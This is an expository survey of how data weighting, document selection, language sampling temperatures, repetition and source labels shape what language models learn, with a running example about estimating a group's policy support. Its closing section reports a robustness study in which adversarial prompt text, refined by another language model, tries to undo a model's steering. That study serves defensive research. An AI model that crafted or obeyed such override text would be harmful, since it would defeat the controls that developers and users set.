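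Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, and varied only how strongly the mathematics text counted in the loss. Doubling its weight raised the final score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 27.67 to 38.59, and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 31.40 to 32.27. Larger weights raised the maths score further but eventually lowered the MMLU score. Each setting appears to be a single run, so the small MMLU gain could be luck, but an 11-point gain in maths at the end of training is hard to reconcile with the idea that the effect of weighting fades.

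Their model was also small enough to be limited in Shimodaira's sense, the other condition under which weights matter. A much larger model trained on far more text might respond less to weighting.

Li and colleagues also gave the model the same documents in two stages. With knowledge first and mathematics second, it scored 29.45 on MMLU and 36.62 on GSM8K. In the opposite order it scored 31.78 and 0.76, having forgotten nearly all its mathematics. How well a model represents a group therefore depends on the order of the text as well as the group's total weight in the corpus. The simple sum over sources describes a model whose training mixes the groups evenly throughout.

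Raising a domain's share of the text brings in new documents, which gives a steadier estimate of which way the model should move. Raising its weight in the loss instead makes the model take a larger step from the same documents. With simple gradient descent the expected step is the same either way, but the optimisers developers use in practice rescale their steps, so the equivalence is only approximate. Group B has only 50 documents, so raising its share would mean repeating them. Each would have to appear 19 times to match A's 950, and networks start to memorise under this kind of repetition. If the effect of weighting fades anywhere in a language model, it will probably fade first for the rare groups it is meant to help.

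People usually choose weights for language models to improve performance, which can favour quite different weights from importance weighting. Li and colleagues propose a rule called LARE, which weights each domain in proportion to one over the square root of its current loss. If B's writing had twice the loss of A's, LARE would give B about 0.7 times A's weight, while importance weighting would give it 19 times A's weight. DoReMi, an older method described in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), instead favours the domain where the model is furthest behind a reference model, to reduce that gap. Its weights can swing widely because the losses from a single pass are noisy, so it averages the weights over the run. Neither method uses a target population to set its weights.

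### Selecting documents by estimated weight

Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples from one class changed their networks' predictions, but weighting the loss to make up for the removal did not. They suggested sub-sampling as an alternative to weights when the training set is large enough.

In the example, sub-sampling means keeping all 50 documents from B and a random 50 of the 950 from A. The expected support is 50%, but the chance error is about 4.6 points, compared with 3.3 for weighting all 1,000 documents. The error is larger because sub-sampling discards 900 documents. Discarding documents does much less harm with a web corpus, because developers have more text than they can afford to train on and will discard most of it anyway.

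DSIR, the word-count method of Xie and colleagues, also selects documents instead of weighting the loss. It never picks the same document twice, which limits each document's influence and avoids repeats that can harm training. When Xie and colleagues tried a keyword search instead, only 1.8 million of the 6.1 million documents it returned were distinct.

"Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling" tests DSIR on eight datasets of scientific papers, news and reviews. For each dataset, DSIR selected 25 million passages from the Pile, using the dataset's unlabelled text as the target. An existing model called RoBERTa was trained further on those passages and then scored on the dataset's task. The average score was 82.2 with no extra training, 82.6 with randomly selected text, 83.5 with text picked by experts and 83.8 with DSIR. On the dataset for recognising extremely partisan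 news, DSIR scored below the model with no extra training, although scores varied widely between runs.

The differences were bigger when the target was wrong. Giving each task the worst of the eight selections lowered the score by 6% on average and by 30% for partisan news. A second experiment trained models from scratch, with Wikipedia and books as the target, and tested them on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. DSIR averaged 82.3 and random selection 80.3. Keeping only the highest-weighted documents, instead of drawing in proportion to the weights, gave 81.4. This selects too many of the most typical documents, whereas drawing in proportion to the weights keeps some of the target's variety.

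*Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* repeated the GLUE comparison on a smaller scale, and DSIR came first on five of six tasks. Some of these wins are weak evidence that DSIR is better. On grammatical acceptability, DSIR beat random selection by about 10 points, but the standard deviation across three runs was also about 10.

### Selecting for a benchmark

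*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) targeted benchmarks more openly than earlier work, using a method called BETR (benchmark-targeted ranking). BETR turns more than 14,000 benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million documents into vectors, then ranks the documents by their similarity to each question. A document's score is its best rank across all the questions. BETR then trains a simple classifier to predict which documents score in the top 10% and applies it to the whole pool.

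BETR does not estimate importance weights, and one of its control experiments suggests this may be wise. In that experiment, a classifier trained directly to distinguish benchmark questions from web pages was right 99.5% of the time. Overlap is extremely poor because almost no web page looks like a benchmark question, so weights from such a classifier would be close to useless. Models trained on documents selected with this classifier averaged 59.7 on ten standard benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for BETR.

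The researchers trained more than 500 models of different sizes. BETR needed 35% to 55% of the computing power that the best existing filters needed to reach the same accuracy on the targeted benchmarks. Selecting text for a single benchmark also gave the researchers fairly precise control. A model trained on text selected for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, while one trained on text selected for a test of common-sense sentence completion scored 15.6 on TriviaQA.

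The gains didn't extend to 39 other benchmarks, where the model aimed at the ten standard ones scored 44.2 and a model trained with an ordinary quality filter scored 46.3. When the researchers selected text for the 39 varied benchmarks instead, the model matched or beat the ordinary filter on the ten it had not targeted. Larger models did better with milder filtering, and the best fraction of text to keep rose from about 3% at the smaller end of the range to 30% at the largest scale they considered. This is consistent with Shimodaira's argument, because a larger model can fit one kind of text with less loss on others, though a simpler explanation is that heavily filtered text has too little variety for large models.

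Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, use an even simpler measure than DSIR. They compare how often each word occurs in the benchmark with how often it occurs in the corpus, and compute

−Σ Q(w) log P(w),

where Q(w) is the share of word w in the benchmark and P(w) its share in the corpus. They call this unigram cross-entropy, or UCE, and it is lowest when the two sets of word frequencies match. Their UCE-filter works out how the measure would change if each document were missing, and discards the documents that push it up most.

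Kim and colleagues used the UCE-filter to keep the best-matching 20% of two web corpora, with seven common-sense and science tests as the target. They trained models with 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens, three times for each setting, and compared the results with random selection and their own version of DSIR, given the same target. With the smaller model on one corpus, the average on the targeted tests was 59.1 for random selection, 60.2 for DSIR and 61.9 for the UCE-filter. On four tests outside the target, the scores were 42.6, 41.1 and 43.4, in the same order. DSIR scored below random selection outside the target in all four combinations of corpus and model size. They attributed much of DSIR's weaker performance to a bias linked to document length, which is not surprising because its weight multiplies one ratio per word.

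Kim and colleagues also varied how much text the filter kept. On one corpus the targeted score rose almost linearly with the match in word frequencies, by about 14 points per bit of cross-entropy, and on the other by about 8. Scores on tests outside the target showed no consistent trend. They therefore call their gains an upper bound on what matching can do when the target is known in advance.

*Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) starts from a small model and changes the mix of 17 text domains to bring its predictions closer to those of a chosen larger model. The method multiplies each domain's original weight by e to the power of the difference in average log-likelihood (the larger model's minus the small model's), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This raises the weight of domains where the larger model's advantage is relatively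 large and lowers the weight of those where it is relatively small.

A small model trained from scratch on the new mix was 14.6 bits per byte away from Google's Gemma-2B on the paper's approximate measure, compared with 17.9 for one trained on the original mix. Distillation, which trains a model directly on a target model's output probabilities, worked better where the researchers could compare the two methods. When they tried reweighting with a target model whose training mix they knew, their estimated weights closed only about a fifth of the gap between the original mix and the true one. A model's predictions therefore contain some information about its training mix, but this method recovers the mix only roughly.

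### From tasks to people

These experiments show that selecting text before training can push a language model towards a chosen target, even when the model goes over the text only once or twice. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a corpus to represent a population. But on a benchmark question, a model is scored as correct if it ranks the right answer first, even if it gives that answer a probability of only 40%. The answer to a question about a population is a share, so the probabilities themselves have to be right. A model could improve on every benchmark here while its estimate of support for the policy moved from 32% to 25%.

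A target sample is also much easier to find for a task than for a population. Researchers selecting documents for a benchmark can use its own questions, but to select for a population they would need text from a random sample of its members, written in a form that resembles web documents. If that text included the members' views on the policy, the researchers could count those views. Otherwise, they would be matching documents on style and subject matter and relying on the matched documents to have a representative mix of opinions.

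Suppose that half of B's 50 authors write in a distinctive style and 23 of those 25 support the policy, while the other 25 write just like A and only 12 of them support it. B still has 35 supporters out of 50. A selector that keeps the documents most typical of B's style would take the distinctive half and estimate 92% support for B. Importance weights based on style would do better but would still give a biased estimate. The distinctive documents make up 2.5% of the corpus and 25% of the target, so each gets a weight of 10. The other 975 documents each get a weight of 0.77, whichever group they come from. The estimate for the whole population is then about 46%, not 50%, because the members of B who write like A are still underrepresented.

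Word frequencies can also miss differences of opinion. "I support the ban because it works" and "I don't support the ban because it never works" share most of their words. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores syntax and how words combine, and it failed to rank corpora correctly for tests of grammar and arithmetic and for tests in other languages. Xie and colleagues suggest using DSIR to collect more text on underrepresented groups, but warn that it could amplify any biases in the target examples. Their experiments test neither point.

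A direct test would train one model on the original corpus and another on the reweighted one, give both the same neutral prompts, and compare their answer probabilities with the results of a good survey of the target population. The prompts would need to vary in length because, according to the sum over sources, the two models will differ most when the prompt reveals least about its author. None of the selection experiments described here made that comparison.

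## Giving small languages and domains a larger share of training

Languages are a good large-scale test of reweighting because software can easily detect a document's language and some languages have far more text than others. The usual approach is to sample small languages at a higher rate than their share of the data and repeat their text when it runs out.

A model trained on little Telugu, a language of southern India, predicts it badly, and giving Telugu a larger share of training reduces those errors. Unlike in the example with groups A and B, the larger share should hardly change which authors the model imitates, because a prompt in Telugu already identifies its author as a Telugu writer.

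### Natural, uniform and temperature sampling

Natural sampling draws each language in proportion to the amount of text available, while uniform sampling gives every language the same share. Temperature sampling lies between the two. If language i has n_i tokens, its share is

n_i^(1/τ) / Σ n_j^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over all languages and τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 this is natural sampling, at τ = 2 each share is proportional to the square root of the language's size, and as τ grows the shares become equal. Some papers write the exponent directly, including *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026), which is about speech recognition for Chinese dialects. The formula also works for things other than languages. *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026) uses it with τ = 2 to mix training tasks.

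Suppose three languages have 900, 90 and 10 billion tokens. Their square roots are in the ratio 30 to 9.49 to 3.16, so setting τ = 2 changes their shares from 90%, 9% and 1% to 70%, 22% and 7%. In a run of 1,000 billion tokens, the smallest language gets 74 billion, so the model trains on its 10 billion tokens about seven times. The largest gets 703 billion, which leaves 197 billion of its tokens unused.

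| Shares of training (passes over the text) | 900 billion tokens | 90 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 90% (1.0) | 9% (1.0) | 1% (1.0) |
| Temperature, τ = 2 | 70% (0.8) | 22% (2.5) | 7% (7.4) |
| Temperature, τ = 3.3 | 57% (0.6) | 28% (3.2) | 15% (14.6) |
| Uniform | 33% (0.4) | 33% (3.7) | 33% (33) |
| UniMax, at most 6 passes | 47% (0.5) | 47% (5.2) | 6% (6.0) |

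UniMax, a 2023 method shown in the last row, aims for equal shares but caps the number of passes over each language's data. Languages that would exceed the cap get only the training it allows, and the others split the rest of the run equally. Here the smallest language gets 60 billion tokens and the other two get 470 billion each. The cap prevents heavy repetition of the smallest language's data, but the largest language gets less training than at τ = 3.3, because UniMax gives it the same amount as a language a tenth of its size.

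Temperature sampling is equivalent to flattening importance weights. If the target gave every language an equal share, each language's weight would be proportional to 1/n_i. Raising that weight to the power 1 − 1/τ and multiplying by n_i gives n_i^(1/τ). For groups A and B, temperature sampling at τ = 2 raises B's share from 5% to about 19% and the estimate of support to 37.5%, the same result as taking square roots of the weights.

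These formulas don't use the number of people who speak each language. Equal shares for all languages would be an odd target for representing the world's population, since a language with 100,000 speakers would count as much as Mandarin. Developers choose τ by what works, and their choices differ widely. Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *Equity with Efficiency*, used 1.21 for a mix of eleven languages from Southeast Asia and beyond, which lowered English only from 94.3% to 89.7% of the text. *Polyglot-Lion* (2026) instead repeats recordings in four languages used in Singapore until all four have equal shares, partly to avoid choosing a temperature.

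### Four sampling methods compared

*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 12 languages, with a focus on Russian. Before the main run, the team compared sampling methods by training test models on nearly 50 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average penalty per token. A perplexity of 7 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Because tokens differ between languages, the figures below can be compared only within a column.

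| Perplexity | English | Russian | Bulgarian | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 7.37 | 5.68 | 6.59 | 3.86 |
| Temperature, τ = 1.43 | 7.47 | 5.86 | 6.30 | 3.55 |
| Temperature, τ = 3.33 | 8.42 | 6.01 | 5.92 | 3.22 |
| UniMax, at most 6 passes | 8.68 | 6.14 | 6.68 | 3.87 |

The milder temperature improved performance on Telugu about half as much as the stronger one did, with about a tenth of the damage to English. The damage to Russian, however, was still more than half as large as at the stronger temperature.

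UniMax did the most harm to the large languages and did not help Bulgarian or Telugu, although the team remarked that both methods helped smaller languages. Those two may not have gained because the test models went over Wikipedia several times anyway. If natural sampling already repeated Telugu nearly six times, a cap of six left little room for more repetition.

The team kept natural sampling for the main run because they cared most about English and Russian, but someone who cared most about Telugu could have chosen τ = 3.33 from the same table.

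### How much repetition helps

Once a small language or domain runs out of text, giving it a larger share of training means repeating that text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple studied this repetition in more than 2,000 training runs for *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). They mixed a scarce source with an abundant one that never repeated. In the main experiments, the scarce source was German, cut to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, and the abundant one was English web text. They also tried French, Swahili, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia as scarce sources. The models had between 101 and 805 million parameters.

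The number of passes over the scarce text is

r = h × D_total / D_target,

where h is the scarce source's share of training, D_total the length of the run and D_target the amount of scarce text. When the share forced a lot of repetition, the loss on new German text fell with the first passes and later rose, as the model began to memorise the particular documents it kept seeing. At lower shares or with the smallest models, it levelled off or was still falling when the run ended. The turning point depended on r and not on the share itself. A 20% share can be safe with a billion tokens of German and harmful with 50 million.

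A common rule of thumb, based on experiments that train a model on a single source, is to stop after about four passes over the data. In mixtures with English text, the best number of passes rose with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20. Sedova and colleagues attribute this to the English text, which slowed memorisation by continuing to supply new material.

To predict the loss, they count repeated text at a discount. After r passes, the scarce source is worth

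D_target × [1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

tokens, where r₁ is a constant fitted to the data. Early passes count almost fully, but the total can never exceed 1 + r₁ times the original text. If r₁ were 5, for example, the 7.4 passes that the smallest language gets at τ = 2 would be worth 4.6 passes of new text, and the 33 passes under uniform sampling would be worth 6. Uniform sampling would thus spend another 259 billion tokens of training to gain the equivalent of 14 billion. The formula also includes a penalty that grows with h. When the researchers used it to choose shares, a typical choice wasted 26% of the training compared with the best possible share, whereas a version that counted repeats as new text wasted 88%.

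Larger models began to overfit sooner, so their best number of passes was lower, although they still reached a lower loss than small models at every length of run. The best number of passes for the 10-billion-token language in the example is therefore hard to predict. The language has several times more text than any scarce source in the experiments, and a developer would probably train a much larger model on it. The longer run favours more passes, while the larger model and the larger amount of text favour fewer.

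When training mixed limited amounts of Wikipedia and scientific papers, equal shares gave a lower average loss than shares proportional to each source's size if both sources were fairly large. Proportional shares worked better when both were very small, because equal shares repeated the smaller source too much. Setting the number of passes separately for each source, 35 for Wikipedia and 17 for the papers, beat the best proportional mix.

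Sedova and colleagues also found an alternative to repetition, which is to filter less strictly. They compared the top 1% of an English web corpus, as ranked by a quality filter (only 26 million tokens), with a looser selection from the top 10%. After 30 billion tokens of training, the loss was 2.80 with the strict selection and 2.33 with the looser one. They did not test this on small languages, but if it holds there, developers might get more from a small language by relaxing the filters than by repeating the text that passes them. Relaxing the filters would also bring back some of the writers they remove.

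### Why large languages lose

Giving small languages a larger share of training usually makes a model worse at large ones, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that shares add up to 100%, so a larger share for Telugu leaves less text for English. If so, the loss should disappear when a longer run gives English its tokens back. The other explanation is that languages compete for a model's fixed number of parameters, which would make English worse even with the same amount of English text. This second effect is called the "curse of multilinguality".

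The best evidence that a language's token count matters more than its share of the training text comes from *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025). Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied how much of the text was English. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, the loss on the other languages stayed steady until English took up about 40% of the text, then rose. In a second series, they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top. The models did about as well on the other languages as before, even when English reached 60% of the text.

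Another of their experiments fits neither explanation neatly. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, of which 40 billion were always English. They divided the other 60 billion among 25 to 400 other languages, using either natural sampling or temperature sampling with τ = 3.3. Yet the average score on English benchmarks was 5.5 to 7.5 points lower with temperature sampling.

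Foroutan and colleagues attribute this partly to natural sampling giving more text to German and French, related languages from which a model can learn things that also help with English. They also blame noise, because temperature sampling gives more weight to tiny languages whose text is often poor. Noise can't be the main reason, though, since the gap was already 6.9 points with only the 25 largest languages in the mix. The explanation from related languages is more plausible, but it leaves unexplained why the two models trained on 25 languages differed on the benchmark yet predicted ordinary English text equally well, with a loss of 2.678 for natural and 2.675 for temperature sampling.

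With natural sampling, the English score barely changed, from 50.1 with 25 languages to 49.6 with 400. This is weaker evidence against a curse than it seems, because the 375 added languages received only about 5 billion tokens in total.

In a small test, Gamayun's developers trained two models with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia, one on English alone and one on English and three other languages. After the same number of English tokens, the multilingual model had higher perplexity in English and was worse at predicting the last word of a passage. They also trained models on English paired with either Russian or Chinese. More Russian text kept improving the model's Russian, but beyond a certain point more Chinese text hardly improved its Chinese and hurt its English more than Russian text did. They suspect that the Chinese web text was of low quality, but they note that Russian is also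 closer to English.

The cleanest test keeps the number of tokens per language equal and changes only the model's capacity. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*. A mixture-of-experts model stores several alternative versions of some of its parts, called experts, and uses only one or a few of them for each token, so adding experts adds parameters with little extra computation. They trained 64 such models on 1, 12, 50 or 200 languages, with between 1 and 32 experts.

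Going from 12 to 200 languages raised the loss on the 12 languages in both mixes by 0.080 in a model with one expert, which makes perplexity about 8% higher. The increase was 0.065 with 4 experts and 0.032 with 16. With 32 experts it was 0.014, which is 83% less than with one expert. Repeating part of the experiment with other random starting points gave reductions of 83% and 66%. Each language had as much text as before, so a smaller share of the data can't explain the increase. Adding experts removed most of it, which suggests that the cause was limited model capacity.

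The timing in these runs may explain why other researchers disagree. Early in training, the largest models did better on the 12 languages when they trained on all 200, but later they did worse. Using 32 experts delayed this reversal until about 2.7 times as much computation. Other languages help a model while it is short of text, but once it has seen plenty for its size, they compete for its limited capacity. Foroutan and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter models on about 33 tokens per parameter, while Dag and colleagues trained their models on up to roughly 54 to 92, depending on model size. Foroutan and colleagues may therefore have stopped before capacity began to matter, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

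Dag and colleagues also worked out how much more computation a model with 32 experts needs to expand from 50 to 200 languages without getting worse at the original 50. Giving each of the 50 as much text as before took 1.75 times the original computation. Returning their average loss to its old level took 1.92 times, but 32 of the 50 were still worse off than before, offset in the average by gains in the other 18. Returning every one of the 50 to its old level took 2.32 times. Replacing lost text accounted for most of the extra computation here. The remainder would presumably be larger in a model without experts.

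Changing the order of the training text might also ease the trade-off. Gamayun's main model started with about 37% English and later moved to about 70%. It caught up with a model trained on 70% English from the start on English benchmarks and stayed ahead of it in other languages, possibly because it had seen more text in them. But when Foroutan and colleagues started with English alone or with a few large languages, the loss on the other languages ended up about the same whichever order they used. The only lasting gain was in English, which they attribute to the extra English text in those schedules.

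### Uniform sampling in speech recognition

Results from speech recognition are more favourable to equal shares. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) at Meta describe a system that transcribes more than 1,600 languages. Using a model with a billion parameters, they tried seven combinations of ways to sample between languages and between collections of recordings. They measured the character error rate, roughly the percentage of letters the system gets wrong.

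For languages with little data, the error rate was 26.4% with natural sampling and 21.1% with uniform sampling of both languages and collections, the largest drop in percentage points of any group. The error rate fell from 8.1% to 6.1% for languages with a medium amount of data, and even those with the most data improved, from 6.8% to 6.3%.

Even so, the error rate rose from 3.2% to 3.9% on a collection made up mainly of large, well-served languages. The group with the most data also contains many languages that have far fewer recordings than English, so its average can improve while the very largest languages get worse. The losses are much smaller than in the text experiments, possibly because transcribing speech in a large language takes far less knowledge than writing about everything its speakers write about.

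Keren and colleagues chose a milder setting for their final system, equivalent to τ = 4 between languages and τ = 2 between collections, because uniform sampling had given too much weight to one collection, MMS-lab. That collection covers more than 1,000 languages but comes from a project that gathered mostly religious recordings. Uniform sampling gave the lowest error rate on MMS-lab, 4.5% compared with 6.1% for the milder setting. On collections with noisier sound and more varied speakers, the milder setting's error rate was one to two points lower.

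### The same few authors

Giving a language a larger share of training by repeating its recordings cannot add variety that the recordings lack. Keren and colleagues trained one model on MMS-lab alone and others on all their collections except one, then tested both kinds on the collection left out. On one of these tests the error rate was 36% for the MMS-lab model and 21% for the model with more varied training, although MMS-lab includes every language in the test. Its recordings of those languages came from too narrow a set of speakers and settings.

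Repeated text has the same problem. If group B wrote in its own language, training on its 50 documents many times would probably make the model more fluent in that language, but the effective sample size for B would still be 50. If all 50 documents came from one religious publisher, every extra pass would train the model to attribute that publisher's views to everyone who speaks the language.

Too many passes can make this worse. When the loss on new German text starts to rise, the model is fitting the documents it was trained on at the expense of German in general, and its predictions move towards the opinions and habits of their authors. Perplexity on held-out text from the same source would reveal the memorising, but not that the source is unrepresentative, because the same kind of people wrote the held-out text.

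Getting more authors means collecting more text or speech, or having a model write some, which raises separate questions. Keren and colleagues paid native speakers, recruited through local organisations, to record their languages. The resulting dataset covers more than 300 languages, with an average of 10 hours of transcribed speech in each.

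## Training on documents labelled with their source

In metadata conditioning, a developer puts a short label in front of every training document, such as "group A" or the address of the website it came from, and then trains the model in the usual way. Anyone who wants text of one kind puts the matching label in front of the prompt, so users can choose the mix of groups after training. Weighting or repeating documents fixes the mix before training starts, so a user with a different target population needs a different model.

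In the example with groups A and B, a perfect predictor gives 32% support without a label, 30% after the label "group A" and 70% after "group B". Averaging the two labelled answers equally gives the target's 50%. If the target is instead 80% A, weighting them 80/20 gives 38% without retraining. Labels add no information about B, so its 70% is still based on 50 documents. Unlike sub-sampling, however, labelling keeps all 950 documents from A in training.

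A labelled model can also handle prompts that hint at their author. It assigns the prompt a probability under each label, and the user can turn these probabilities into weights by Bayes' rule, using each source's share of the target population instead of its share of the corpus. Averaging the model's predictions under each label with these weights gives the same result as a perfect predictor trained on the reweighted corpus.

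### Control codes and preference tags

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, on 140 GB of text, putting a "control code" such as Wikipedia, Books, Horror or Reviews at the start of every sequence. From the opening "A knife", the model generated a scene with a screaming woman under the Horror code and a satisfied customer's comment under Reviews.

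For one part of the corpus, the code was the full web address of the page, and the model also responded to addresses that the researchers made up. One was a CNN address, dated 20 September, about a US president meeting a British prime minister. The model wrote about Trump and May when the year in the address was 2018, and about Bush and Blair when it was 2007, although Gordon Brown had replaced Blair by that September.

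Keskar and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to rank the sources most likely to have produced a given sentence. Using each source's share of the corpus as its prior put large sources first too often, so they gave every source an equal prior. The rankings were still sensitive to small changes in the text. For example, the top-ranked source for "Global warming is a lie" was a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions when the sentence ended with a full stop, and one for simple explanations when it didn't. Using a labelled model to infer which group a short prompt came from is likely to be similarly noisy.

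Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used labels to keep a model from imitating bad text. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code in the corpus, and they put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of each one. To generate text, they prompted the model with the "good" tag. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without tags.

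They tried several other methods on the same data with the same small model of 124 million parameters. One weighted each sentence's training loss by a factor that grew with its score. It reduced toxicity only slightly and made the model noticeably worse in general. Filtering out the bad documents reduced toxicity much more, but it damaged the model's general ability on two of the three tasks. Tags did better because the model could still learn from the bad text without producing it by default. The weights were meant to avoid bad text, not to match a population, so the result doesn't settle how weighting and tagging compare for groups like A and B.

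Tags also worked better when they were present from the start of training. On a test of how much personal information the model produced, the model scored 0.0013 with tags throughout training and 0.0018 with tags only in the second half.

### Web addresses and the cooldown

Most web corpora record where each document came from, so web addresses are the easiest labels to obtain. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called MeCo that uses them. For the first 90% of training, every document starts with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model reads this line, but the training loss is computed only on the document. The last 10% of training is a "cooldown" on documents without addresses.

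MeCo includes the cooldown because most people will use the model without labels. A model that saw addresses throughout training averaged 50.3 on ten standard benchmarks when used without them, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model. With the cooldown, the average was 56.7. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach that score and MeCo needed 160 billion, hence the claim that it saves up to 33% of the data. Each figure comes from a single training run.

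The addresses also steered the model after the cooldown. On a test of common-sense questions with no worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7 without an address, 53.6 with the address of the message board 4chan and 60.9 with the address of a trivia site. Plausible invented addresses also helped. Starting with Wikipedia's address made the model's output less toxic, and reduced toxicity more than it did for an ordinary model.

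Like other benchmark scores, these results don't show whether the model reproduces the proportions of opinions among the people who write on a site. Gao and colleagues also did not study how labels interact with the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

Replacing every address with a random string left the benchmark average unchanged at 56.7. Labels therefore seem to speed up training as long as they group documents by origin. Steering the model with an invented address, however, can work only if the model has learned what the parts of an address mean.

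### Which labels help

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared three kinds of label on a model with 1.5 billion parameters: the full web address, a score for educational quality, and a combination of topic and format such as "Health, Knowledge Article". They left one in ten documents unlabelled, spread evenly throughout training. Only addresses made training faster. After 60 billion tokens, the model with addresses matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Adding quality scores to the addresses removed the gain. Fan and colleagues also couldn't reproduce MeCo's advantage using its own schedule. Their data and tests were different, so this doesn't refute Gao and colleagues' results, but the size of the benefit clearly depends on the set-up.

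The quality and topic labels failed partly because they were too coarse. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) replaced the three quality levels with two-digit scores and the 576 topic and format combinations with free descriptions written by a language model. Both changes sped up training, but combining the detailed scores with addresses still gave no added benefit by the end of training. The differences are all small. The ordinary model scored 46.7 on average, and the best labelled model scored 47.7.

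Topic and format labels did much better at steering. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* describes a way to exaggerate a label's effect. The model scores each possible next word with and without the label, and the user computes

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label).

Setting γ = 1 uses the label in the ordinary way, and a larger γ pushes the text further towards the label. With γ = 1.5, health texts from a model trained on topic labels scored 9.07 out of 10 when rated by another language model, compared with 7.66 for texts from an ordinary model. With a label for fashion blogs and γ = 2, the model wrote that Julius Caesar's assassins killed him because of his taste in makeup.

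Exaggeration is harmful when the user wants to know what share of a group holds a view. Suppose the only possible answers are support and opposition. The unlabelled model gives 32% support, and the label "group B" gives 70%. The formula raises this to 84% at γ = 1.5 and 92% at γ = 2, which overstates how far B's views are from A's.

### Short prompts without a label

Training with labels can make a model worse when the user doesn't supply them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using artificial languages, where the source of every sequence is known exactly. A sequence grows in five stages, and each stage uses one of two sets of rules, so there are 32 possible grammars. In training, half the sequences came with labels revealing the choice of rules at none, one, three or five stages, and the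 rest had blanks in place of labels.

At test time, the researchers gave each model the first few symbols of a sequence, without a label, and checked whether it could finish the sequence grammatically.

| Stages labelled in training | 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
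| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The models trained with detailed labels almost always failed when given five symbols. Given 25 or more, they did about as well as the model trained without labels, or slightly better.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two parts, as in the sum over sources: inferring the label from the prompt, and continuing the text given the label. Putting a label in front of a document makes the second part easier to learn but removes the need for the first. The model therefore learns to infer the label less well, which matters most when the prompt contains few clues. The researchers tested this by trying to read the choice of rules from the models' internal states. After five symbols, this worked little better than chance for the models trained with three or five labels, but it worked clearly better for the model trained without labels.

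The explanation may be incomplete. A model that was much worse at identifying the grammar after five symbols should also be worse at predicting the next symbol, but the average penalty at that point was 0.887 with or without labels. Still, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* found a similar pattern in real text. Its model with addresses beat the ordinary one when the prompt included five worked examples (47.8 against 46.7), but hardly at all when it included none (46.9 against 46.7).

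A question about someone's views is usually a short prompt, which gives the model little text from which to infer the group. If a model trained with labels has learned to infer the group badly, its answer without a label in the example might not even match the corpus's 32%. Supplying the label every time is safer.

### A label that the text cannot overwrite

A perfect predictor given the label "group B" will still predict 70% when the text that follows is a formally worded questionnaire, even if such text is 100 times more typical of A's writing. With a real model, the label is only a few words at the top of the prompt, and a long text after it can shift the prediction towards group A.

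*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, the model infers the source from the text so far, so whoever writes that text controls the inference. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can be enough to make the model infer Reddit instead of Wikipedia.

Their model, Mancelle-3B, receives its labels through a separate encoder network. The network that produces text can read from the encoder at every step, but nothing flows back, so no wording in the prompt can change the encoder's output. The labels are 844 features of the text's content, which the researchers extracted from the internal activity of another model, and each stretch of roughly 256 tokens gets a new set. They also spliced different documents together in training, so that the preceding text was of little use for predicting what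 came next and the model had to rely on its labels.

They tested the model by steering it towards a concept and then adding text to the prompt to undo the steering. In one attack, a language model repeatedly proposed and refined the added text. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its original score for expressing the concept, while two other models of similar size, which received the concept as an instruction in the prompt, kept 26% and 19%. A third model, trained on the same steered conversations as Mancelle-3B, kept 85%, but it did much worse against a stronger attack that learned from experience. That attack removed 21 of its 47 concepts, compared with 2 of 37 for Mancelle-3B. In a comparison between smaller models with the same data and almost the same number of parameters, the one with the separate channel also resisted attack much better.

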